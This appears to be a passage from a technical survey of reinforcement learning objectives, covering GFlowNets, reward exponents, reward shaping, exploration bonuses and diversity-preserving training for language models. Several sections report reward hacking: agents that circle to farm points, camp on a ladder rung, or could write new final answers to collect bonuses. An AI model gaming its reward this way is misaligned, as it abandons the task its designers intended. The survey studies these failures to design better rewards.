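Bengio and colleagues tested their original GFlowNet on small molecules, using a learned model to predict how strongly each one would bind to a protein. The model's 300,000 training molecules included 233 with a score above 8. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 molecules above that score, of which 39 were in the dataset. Its best 1,000 molecules had an average pairwise similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.62 for PPO. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 different core structures among molecules scoring above 8, while MARS, which searches by making repeated small changes, found fewer than 100.

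### When mediocre outcomes outnumber excellent ones

Proportional sampling gives each excellent outcome more probability than each mediocre one, but the mediocre ones can win by sheer numbers. Suppose a million outcomes are worth 1 each and ten are worth 1,000 each. At α = 1, the mediocre outcomes have a total weight of 1,000,000 and the excellent ones 10,000:

| α | Share of samples that are excellent |
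|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 99.99% |

A policy that maximised expected reward would produce only excellent outcomes, though perhaps always the same one. The exponent needed to make half the samples excellent is

α = ln(N / n) / ln(R / r)

where N outcomes are worth r and n are worth R. In this example it is 1.7. If the excellent outcomes were worth only 2 instead of 1,000, it would be 16.6.

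Zhang, Rainone and colleagues trained a model to divide a program's operations among four processors (*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, 2023). They first set the reward equal to the speedup over a single processor, which cannot exceed 4. Under that reward, a schedule with a speedup of 3.2 is only 3% more likely to be sampled than one with a speedup of 3.1. Slow schedules also vastly outnumber fast ones, so the researchers needed a prohibitive number of samples to get a fast one.

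Their remedy was an exponential reward:

ln R = (U − m) / σ

Here U is the speedup, m is the number of processors, and σ is a temperature with the opposite effect to α. At σ = 0.005, the value they used for sampling, the faster of those two schedules is about 500 million times as likely as the slower one. The target then strongly favours faster schedules and is no longer proportional to speedup.

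Even so, the GFlowNet produced a more varied set of schedules than PPO, and this helped when the reward was inaccurate. Both methods trained on a quick estimate of running time that assumed instant data transfer between processors. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 schedules from each, kept the 100 with the best estimates, and tested those on three more realistic simulations:

| Method | Estimated speedup | Misjudged running times | Limited bandwidth | Slow connections |
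|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

PPO did best on the estimate it had trained on, but the GFlowNet did better when moving data took a lot of resources. PPO's results also varied widely between runs. These figures come from a single program.

### Learning every exponent at once

The right exponent is hard to know in advance. If it is too low, the policy mostly samples mediocre outcomes. If it is too high, the policy loses variety and training can become unstable, because almost all the flow must pass through a few paths that the policy has rarely tried.

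A temperature-conditional model takes the exponent α as an extra input, so it can learn the targets for many exponents. During training, the exponent changes from batch to batch. The loss is trajectory balance with R(x)^α in place of R(x), and Z becomes a function of α. In the four-outcome example, Z would be 5.2 at α = 0.5, 12 at α = 1 and 102 at α = 2. After training, a user can set a low exponent to get varied outcomes or a high one to get a narrow set of the best. Zhang and colleagues trained their scheduler this way, drawing σ at random. Lowering σ after training shifted the samples towards faster schedules, even at a value below the range used in training.

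Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, found that feeding the exponent α into the network made training numerically harder than training a separate model for each exponent. They instead divide the policy's logits (its raw scores before the softmax) by a learned function of α. This suits the problem well because, if one action decides the outcome, the correct logits are α ln R, so changing α only rescales them.

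When an object takes several steps to build, rescaling alone is not exact, because the flow through an early junction is a sum of many rewards, each raised to α. Kim and colleagues therefore also tried combining rescaling with the older design. Their change made the loss fall faster and more smoothly, and helped the model find new high-reward objects from a fixed dataset. During exploration, they also sampled at many exponents, so that low exponents could supply variety to a model that would later be used at high ones.

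### Finding the good outcomes in the first place

The proportional target sets how common each good outcome should be, but training still has to find those outcomes. *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) keeps several versions of the policy's last layer and picks one at random to generate each training path. Their outputs differ most where the model has learned least, so the random choice directs exploration there. On strings of 120 bits, the method found 60% more modes than training on the policy's own samples or adding random noise, with the same target and about 15% more computation.

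Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* that standard GFlowNet losses implicitly give the forward policy P_F and the backward policy P_B equal weight. They make the forward weight w in the loss adjustable (they call it α, but it is unrelated to the reward exponent). Setting w above 0.5 concentrates the policy on high rewards sooner, and setting it below 0.5 keeps the policy exploring for longer.

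An unequal weight can stop a GFlowNet from sampling objects in proportion to their reward. In the trajectory balance version, it effectively multiplies the reward by (1 − w)/w for every step of the path. At w = 0.6, each extra step reduces an object's effective reward by a third, which favours objects with short paths. Chen, Drapeau and colleagues therefore start with an unequal weight and gradually return it to 0.5.

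This schedule increased the number of distinct high-reward objects found during training by up to ten times, but the gain depended heavily on the loss. In one version of a set-building task, it raised the count from 24.8 to 55.8 with one standard loss. With another, which also used rewards for unfinished sets, the count rose only from 89.6 to 90.0.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues, whose log-ratio theorem describes how common outcomes pull ahead, propose a way to reach the proportional target with ordinary policy-gradient software. Inverse probability scaling divides each outcome's reward by its current probability p(y), so a rare success earns more than a common one. The gradient treats this divisor as a constant. The average update is then

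Σ p(y) · ( R(y) / p(y) ) · ∇ ln p(y) = Σ R(y) ∇ ln p(y)

The probability p(y) that multiplied each update has cancelled out, leaving the gradient of Σ R(y) ln p(y), a log-likelihood that weights each outcome by its reward. Its maximum is at p(y) = R(y) / Σ R(z), which is also the target distribution of a GFlowNet with α = 1.

For a softmax policy, the push on outcome y is R(y) − p(y) Σ R(z). At the start of the four-outcome example, the pushes are −6.2 for A, −2.6 for B, −1.1 for C and +9.9 for D. D's push is 110 times as strong as under expected reward. All four pushes are zero when D has 83% of the probability and A and B have 8.3% each. Sinha and colleagues prove that exact training always converges to this point.

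MaxRL also uses a logarithm, but of the total probability of success, which does not depend on how that probability is divided among correct answers. Here the probability of each outcome has its own logarithm. If A and B were the only successes and each earned 1, a 90/10 split would score −2.41 and an even split −1.39, so training would move towards the even split.

### Counting identical outcomes

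The true probabilities are unknown, so IPS-GRPO, the version built on GRPO, estimates them from each outcome's frequency within its group of samples. If a group of 16 contains ten As, four Bs, one C and one D, the scaled rewards are 1.6, 4, 0 and 160. A floor on the frequency prevents extreme values. For example, a floor of 0.2 reduces D's scaled reward to 50. GRPO then normalises the scaled rewards as usual.

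This method requires a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same. If all 16 samples in a group count as different, every frequency is 1/16 and every reward grows by the same factor. GRPO's normalisation removes that factor, so the method has no effect. Two solutions to a mathematics problem almost never match word for word, so the method would need a reliable way to group solutions by approach. Grouping them by final answer would treat every correct solution as the same outcome.

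The scaling also cannot boost an outcome that is missing from the group. At a probability of 1%, D appears in 15% of groups of 16, so its average pull before normalisation is about 1.5, instead of the 10 in the exact equation.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on grids with several equally good corners and measured how far the policy was from sampling outcomes in proportion to their reward. In two dimensions, the method's error was 0.0030, compared with 0.028 for GRPO, which went to a single corner. In four dimensions, with 16 good regions instead of four, the difference was small, with an error of 0.00037 for the method and 0.00052 for GRPO.

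The gains were larger on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The tasks were to propose cause-and-effect graphs that fit some observations, block structures that match a view from above, and logical formulas that fit a partial table of results. Sinha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a reward of 1 for any valid answer, then measured the share of valid answers that its samples covered:

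| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

HypoSpace suits the method unusually well because a program can detect when two answers are equivalent, for example when two formulas differ only in the order of their terms.

The causal graph result also comes from the best of the 15 settings tested. With groups of four, coverage was 17.6%, barely above GRPO. With groups of eight, raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 increased coverage from 27.5% to 42.0%, even though a higher floor weakens the correction. With groups of 32, the same change lowered coverage from 35.3% to 25.6%. The theory does not predict this pattern, and a new task would probably need its own tuning.

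In drug discovery, the researchers replaced the learning rule of REINVENT, the molecule-writing program also used to test MARA. The reward combined predicted binding, drug-likeness and whether a chemist could make the molecule. With 10,000 reward evaluations, the number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371, and the number above 0.85 from 418 to 1,580. On a harder task that allowed only certain reactions, REINVENT found one molecule above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations and the new version found 1,478. The method finds many more good molecules, but these counts don't measure how many different kinds it finds. The experiments also kept a KL penalty, so their exact target was a compromise between the reward and the pretrained model.

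### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, brought the trajectory balance loss to language models that write long chains of reasoning. They describe the method as sampling answers in proportion to their rewards, but the target they train towards is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( βr(y) )

with β = 15 and rewards normalised within each group. This is the exponential form of the optimum under a KL penalty, with τ = 1/15, so a rare correct method stays as rare relative to a common one as it was in the reference model.

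FlowRL also divides each log-probability by the length of the answer to keep long answers from destabilising training. This makes the target much more selective. If half the answers in a group are correct, the normalised rewards of a correct and an incorrect answer differ by 2. Under the formula above, the correct answer is then exp(30) times as likely, if the reference favours neither. When both answers have 1,000 tokens, dividing by length raises that exponent from 30 to 30,000.

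On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL raised the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL reached 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. At both sizes, FlowRL scored lower than PPO and GRPO on one benchmark, AMC 2023. On a coding benchmark, FlowRL's pass@16 was 56.3%, compared with 54.5% for PPO. When a language model scored the diversity of solutions to AIME problems, FlowRL's score was nearly twice PPO's.

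The choice of target may not explain these gains. Removing a correction for samples from a slightly older version of the policy lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's.

In tests by Sinha and colleagues, FlowRL did no better than GRPO at keeping several good outcomes. It covered fewer valid answers on two of the three HypoSpace tasks and only slightly more on the third. Its error matched GRPO's on both grids, and in two dimensions it also went to a single corner.

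The grid failure probably occurs because FlowRL's loss leaves out the backward policy P_B. This is correct for text but not for a grid, where many paths lead to the same cell. On an 8-by-8 grid where each action moves one step along one axis, 3,432 paths lead from the starting corner to the opposite one, but only 2 lead to the cell diagonally next to the start. A loss that treats every path as a separate outcome will strongly favour the far corner, even if both cells earn the same reward.

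## Reward shaping and exploration bonuses

Every objective described so far can make a rare success more common only after the policy has sampled it. Reward shaping helps an agent reach that first success by giving extra rewards along the way, for example for each step closer to a goal. However, the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the goal.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), uses a bicycle example to show how a shaping reward can teach an agent to avoid finishing its task. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward and back again now earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so a rider that circles forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they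 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

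F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discounting, a step forward earns a shaping reward of 3 and a step back earns −3. These cancel over a round trip, so the total reward is −2, just as it was without shaping.

To see why this never changes the best policy, add up the shaping rewards for an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

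(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens to the potential of every state in between, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the agent's starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. The argument holds from any state, and for endless tasks if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

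Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential-based shaping and rescaling all the rewards are the only changes to the reward function guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal.

### Two exits

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor next to an exit that gives a reward of 1. A second exit gives a reward of 10, but the agent cannot reach it before step 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the far exit is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 1.35 at the start, so it is the better choice.

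An agent that steps forward or back at random reaches the far exit before the near one in one episode out of 21. From the other 20, it learns that going back earns a reward of 1. Once it steps back 70% of the time, its chance of reaching the far exit first is about one in 40 million.

The ideal potential is the discounted value of the far exit from each position, which rises from 1.35 at the start to 10 just before the exit. With this potential, every step forward gives a shaped reward of exactly 0, while a step back gives a penalty of 19% of the current potential. Taking the near exit gives 1 − 1.35 = −0.35. The agent gets immediate evidence against each wrong move, so it can find the far exit quickly. The far exit is still better by 0.35, the same margin as without shaping.

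A plain bonus of 0.5 at the near exit raises its value to 1.5 and reverses the choice. Potential-based shaping can do the same if the designer carelessly gives the near exit a potential of 0.56 instead of zero, because the term γΦ(s_T) then acts as a bonus of 0.5.

Knowing the ideal potential would nearly solve the task, so in practice designers use estimates. In one of the original experiments, an agent had to cross a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The agent learned faster with this potential than without it. A poor potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

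### Why this kind of shaping adds no variety

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, so an optimal deterministic policy stays optimal and two equally good options stay equally good. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that advantages do not change either, because shaping lowers the value of a state and of every action in it by the same amount.

The four-outcome example has only one step, so shaping subtracts the same number from the rewards of A, B, C and D. Subtracting the average reward cancels that number, so shaping leaves the policy-gradient update unchanged. The same is true of a language model that receives one reward for a complete answer.

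In longer tasks, shaping can affect what the agent finds first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for an agent that learns action values, shaping has the same effect as starting from better initial estimates. Different initial estimates may lead the agent to one of two equally good solutions instead of the other, but shaping does not reward it for keeping both.

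### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

A designer who does not know which states are promising can reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar ones. The classic exploration bonus depends on N(s), the number of earlier visits to state s:

bonus(s) = β / √N(s)

The coefficient β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average of N observations is proportional to 1/√N.

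In a video game, almost every screen is new in some detail, so exact counts are useless. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. A model estimates the probability ρ of a screen, learns from that screen once, and then gives a new estimate ρ′. The pseudo-count is

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if a screen made up 2 of the first 10 observations and then appears again, a model based only on frequencies raises the screen's estimated probability from 2/10 to 3/11. The formula gives N = 2, the correct count. With a model that generalises across similar screens, a new screen that resembles earlier ones also gets a count above zero.

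In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player must cross rooms full of traps to reach a few widely spaced rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero, but an agent trained with an exploration bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level within 50 million frames.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave the agent a bonus for novelty, which they measured by prediction error. One neural network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to predict its output for each screen the agent sees. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and falls with experience. In Montezuma's Revenge, PPO averaged 8,152 points with this bonus and 2,497 without it, while the human average was 4,753. In Pitfall!, where rewards are rarer, the agent found no positive reward with or without the bonus.

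An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw this "noisy TV" problem in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent on the border between two rooms could not predict which room it would be in next. It moved back and forth between them and averaged only 400 points. Predicting the random network's output avoids this problem because that output is always the same for a given screen.

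### Fading the bonus out

Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses can change which policy is best. As long as they are large enough to matter, the agent is maximising the reward plus the bonus instead of the reward alone, so designers want the bonuses to fade. A count bonus falls to a tenth of its initial size after 100 visits, and a prediction-error bonus shrinks as the predictor learns. A designer can also lower β on a schedule.

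A bonus can still affect behaviour late in training. Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often sought out danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that dangerous situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, offer a more principled solution. They let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced, such as the number of different states visited so far, and base the added reward only on changes in that potential. If the potential can never fall and has an upper limit, the increases eventually run out. They prove that the policy the agent settles on is then optimal for the real reward.

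Another solution keeps novelty out of the training reward. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of a game with random moves. At regular intervals, the method finds the surviving copy with the most points, using novelty to break ties, and restarts failed copies from its position. A policy then learns to reproduce the best runs, using only the game's own reward. The policy averaged 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 in Pitfall!. The search failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty measure, so novelty was essential for finding the rewards even though the policy was never rewarded for it. The method also needs a simulator that can return to any saved position. The agent of Burda and colleagues did not use one, so separating search from training does not alone explain the higher scores.

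### Varied experience can be uninformative

Fading the bonus does not help if it sends the agent to the wrong places. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, constructed an example with a machine whose alarm will ring once at an unknown time, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows.

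Inspection is more informative than watching the display, since an agent that knows the display's probabilities could generate the same patterns itself. But the display keeps producing a wider mix of observations, so watching it earns a larger count bonus. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection. Rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice.

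Viteri and colleagues also prove that some rewards avoid this mistake. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent considers each one possible, rewarding the total undiscounted information it gains about which one is real always favours better exploration. These results apply to the best policy for each reward, which a learning algorithm may not find in practice.

### Count bonuses for language models

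Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, applied count bonuses to mathematics problems. A model can write an enormous number of different solutions, but they found fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even with many samples. They therefore counted how often the model had given each final answer a to problem x:

bonus(x, a) = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

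The update did not apply the bonus to the tokens of the final answer. Otherwise the model could have earned the bonus by writing a new number at the end of the same reasoning.

The plain bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not consistently improve results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect it encourages the model to repeat wrong answers. In a game with random events, trying an action again can reveal more about its value, but an automatic checker scores the same answer the same way every time. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus for its first three appearances and a penalty after the fourth.

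The table gives pass@1 and pass@32 at the end of training, in percent, averaged over four test sets. Each model trained separately on an easier set of problems (MATH) and a harder one (DAPO):

| Training | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, DAPO | Qwen 7B, MATH | Qwen 7B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Plain count bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
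| Count bonus minus a constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |

The plain bonus helped Llama but slightly hurt Qwen's pass@1. Subtracting a constant improved every result over GRPO except Qwen's pass@32 after training on MATH. Most of the gains are small, and some are within the variation between the three runs per setting.

Even a successful count bonus of this kind does little to preserve different methods, because all correct solutions to a problem share one count. It also rewards variety over the course of training rather than within a batch. Song and colleagues note that a model could maximise the bonus by giving the same answer throughout a batch, as long as that answer had been the rarest so far. Bonuses that compare the outputs in a batch address this more directly.

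Other methods limit the bonus so that it cannot outweigh the reward for correctness. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability, but caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. If wrong answers earn 0, only correct ones can therefore receive a bonus. *Count Counts* (2025) scales its bonus down and ignores isolated tokens with unusually high novelty.

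A bonus may also be unnecessary when the model already tries many approaches. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model that answers questions by searching through documents. Rewarding only correct answers worked at least as well as adding a small bonus for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had found. But the comparison is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 8 of its 10 passes over the data.

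### Small rewards that beat a large one

An agent can ignore a large reward that it knows about if smaller ones are easy to repeat. In the corridor, a reward of 0.15 on every step, collected forever, has a discounted value of 0.15 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5 at the start, compared with 1.35 for an exit reward of 10. Clipping and concave transforms make this more likely.

The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats. It never finished the race, but it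 still scored about 20% higher than human players.

Experts make similar mistakes in much simpler settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to write a reward function for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its task was to spend as little time hungry as possible. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward function did not do the task. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much reward as having eaten, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink.

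Booth and colleagues found that the experts typically judged how good each situation was compared with the others. A learning algorithm instead adds up the rewards over time, so a modest reward for an intermediate step can become the largest part of the total.

### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can go wrong even in an environment with three states. The agent usually waits in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state, but each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1, and the agent can either stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After the goal, the agent returns to the common state.

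With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always tries to move on and earns 0.97 per step on average. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The intermediate state has a bad reward but a high value, because it leads straight to the goal. Suppose the designer's reward function mixes the two, with 97% of the weight on the true reward and 3% on the value:

| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Mixed reward |
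|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the mixed reward, the agent can collect 1.9 on every step by staying in the intermediate state. The reward at the goal is about 50 times larger, but going there sends the agent back to the common state for about 100 steps, so it averages only 1.0 per step. The best policy under the mixed reward is therefore the worst one under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect once M is large enough and ε small enough.

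Using the same values as a potential would do no harm. Without discounting, the agent would receive 97.1 for reaching the intermediate state, nothing for staying there and 2.0 for moving on to the goal, and would lose 99.0 on returning to the common state. The problem comes from rewarding the agent repeatedly for being in a promising state, instead of only for its progress towards it.

The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often and can easily return to, or stay in, states that are promising but give little reward. Rare high-value outcomes meet the first condition almost by definition.

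Reward models learned from human choices are especially prone to confusing reward with value. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. The standard learning method assumes that they judge only the rewards within each clip, so it treats the future reward they expect from the final position as a reward for reaching it. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where each clip shows a single move from the same starting state, the method learns the value function instead of the reward.

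In a 2018 experiment, an agent played Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder and take a key, after which the game would end and the agent would receive no more reward. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

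## Objectives designed to keep several good solutions

Count bonuses reward answers that have been rare over the whole of training. Other methods compare answers within a batch, so a correct answer receives a smaller reward when the batch contains several others like it.

### Distance from the other samples

DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies each answer's reward by its average distance from the other n − 1 answers to the same prompt:

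r′(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) × (1/(n − 1)) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The sum is over the other answers. The distance d is 0 if a trained classifier labels two answers as having the same meaning, and 1 otherwise.

In the running example without D, A and B are correct and earn 1, while C fails. If a group of eight samples contains five As, one B and two Cs, three of the other seven samples differ from any given A, so each A earns 3/7, or about 0.43. B differs from all seven others and keeps its full reward of 1, while each C still earns 0.

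Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide by similarity instead:

r′(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) / (1 + Σ s(yᵢ, yⱼ))

Here s is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers, which are lists of numbers that a small pretrained model uses to represent them. If s were exactly 1 for answers of the same kind and 0 for all others, each A would earn 1/5 and B would earn 1. The formula would then divide each reward by the number of answers of that kind, much as inverse probability scaling does.

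### Multiplying and adding

Both formulas give a failure no reward, however unusual it is. Adding a diversity bonus with weight w does not guarantee this. A failure unlike anything else in the group would receive w, and a correct answer identical to all the others would receive 1, so the failure would get the higher reward if w were above 1.

This protection works only if failures receive a reward of exactly 0. If a learned reward model scores a bad answer at −2, multiplying by a diversity of 0.3 raises the score to −0.6, so bad answers are penalized less when they are similar.

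Li and colleagues compared the options on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, and the last column counts distinct kinds of answer to the same prompt:

| Training | Win rate | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
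| Quality times diversity (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Multiplying the two scores worked only slightly better than adding them here, and on a creative-writing test adding did about as well. The version that added the scores first put them on a common scale, which multiplying makes unnecessary. DARLING also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That change alone accounts for more than half of its gain in win rate over GRPO, but almost none of its gain in variety.

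On four mathematics competitions, DARLING raised the average pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and its pass@128 to 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. The evidence for DRA-GRPO is weaker. The method raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7%, but these are pass@1 scores, which do not measure variety. The largest gain, on AIME 2024, amounts to two more problems solved out of 30.

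### Scoring a whole set

Polychromic objectives, which Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, give one score to a whole set of attempts:

f(y₁, …, yₙ) = [ (1/n) Σ R(yᵢ) ] × d(y₁, …, yₙ)

The mean reward and the diversity d both lie between 0 and 1. Every attempt in the set gets the same advantage, which is the set's score minus the average score of such sets.

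Suppose the diversity d is the number of distinct kinds in the set divided by n. A set of four As has a mean reward of 1 and a diversity of 0.25, so it scores 0.25. A set with one A, one B and two different failures has a mean reward of 0.5 and a diversity of 1, so it scores 0.5. Training therefore reinforces the second set more strongly and makes its two failures more likely along with A and B. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because an attempt that explores something new may fail now and lead to a success later.

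They built the objective into PPO and tested it on the grid navigation tasks BabyAI and Minigrid, and on a set of tasks called Algorithmic Creativity. The trained policies succeeded more often, solved a larger range of starting configurations and had a much higher pass@k. To compare several attempts from the same point mid-episode, the method has to return the environment to that point, which many real tasks do not allow.

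### Rewarding rare correct answers

When an automatic checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1, a method can give more weight to the correct answers that the policy rarely produces, without measuring the distance between answers.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs. Their unlikeliness reward ranks the G samples in a group from the most likely (rank 0) to the least likely, and sets

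r = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G)

With 32 samples, a correct proof earns between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on its rank, and a failed one earns 0. If 31 of the 32 proofs are correct, the mean reward is about 0.84. The most likely correct proof earns less than that, so training lowers its probability. He et al.'s statement that correctness still decides the direction of every update is therefore not quite true.

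The untrained model solved 7,707 of 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts each. During a single pass over the same theorems, the model trained with GRPO solved 7,860 and the one trained with the unlikeliness reward solved 8,023, though the unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1 on held-out theorems.

Part of this gain comes simply from taking two optimisation steps per batch instead of one. Without the unlikeliness reward, this change led to 8,008 solved theorems. GRPO stops raising an answer's probability once it has grown by a set factor, so the second step mostly affects rare answers that have not reached that limit. All the improved versions also used a stronger KL penalty than plain GRPO, although He and colleagues found that the penalty alone did not help much.

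Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, reward rare strategies instead of rare texts. A larger language model reads all eight answers to a problem and sorts them by approach, ignoring differences in notation and wording. The method then multiplies each answer's GRPO advantage by

1 / fᶜ

where f is the number of answers in the group with the same approach and c, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.

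Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, start from the policy they want, which never fails and gives all correct answers the same probability. Let Z be the total probability of a correct answer, q the way the policy divides Z among the correct answers, and u an even division. Their objective, UCPO, is

ln Z − λ KL(u ‖ q)

MaxRL maximises the first term. The second depends on how the policy divides its successes among the correct answers, and for any λ above zero, an even division is the only optimum. In practice, UCPO keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to the n correct samples but redistributes it. It divides a fraction 1 − λ equally among the samples and the remaining fraction λ in proportion to 1/π(y), so unlikely answers get more.

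The methods can be compared on the group of five As, one B and two Cs. The advantages below leave out any division by the standard deviation. They assume c = 1, λ = 0.5 and a policy that produces A five times as often as B:

| Method | Each A | B | Each C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| DARLING | +0.04 | +0.61 | −0.39 |
| DRA-GRPO | −0.05 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
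| Uniqueness-aware | +0.05 | +0.25 | −0.38 |
| UCPO | +0.20 | +0.50 | −0.75 |

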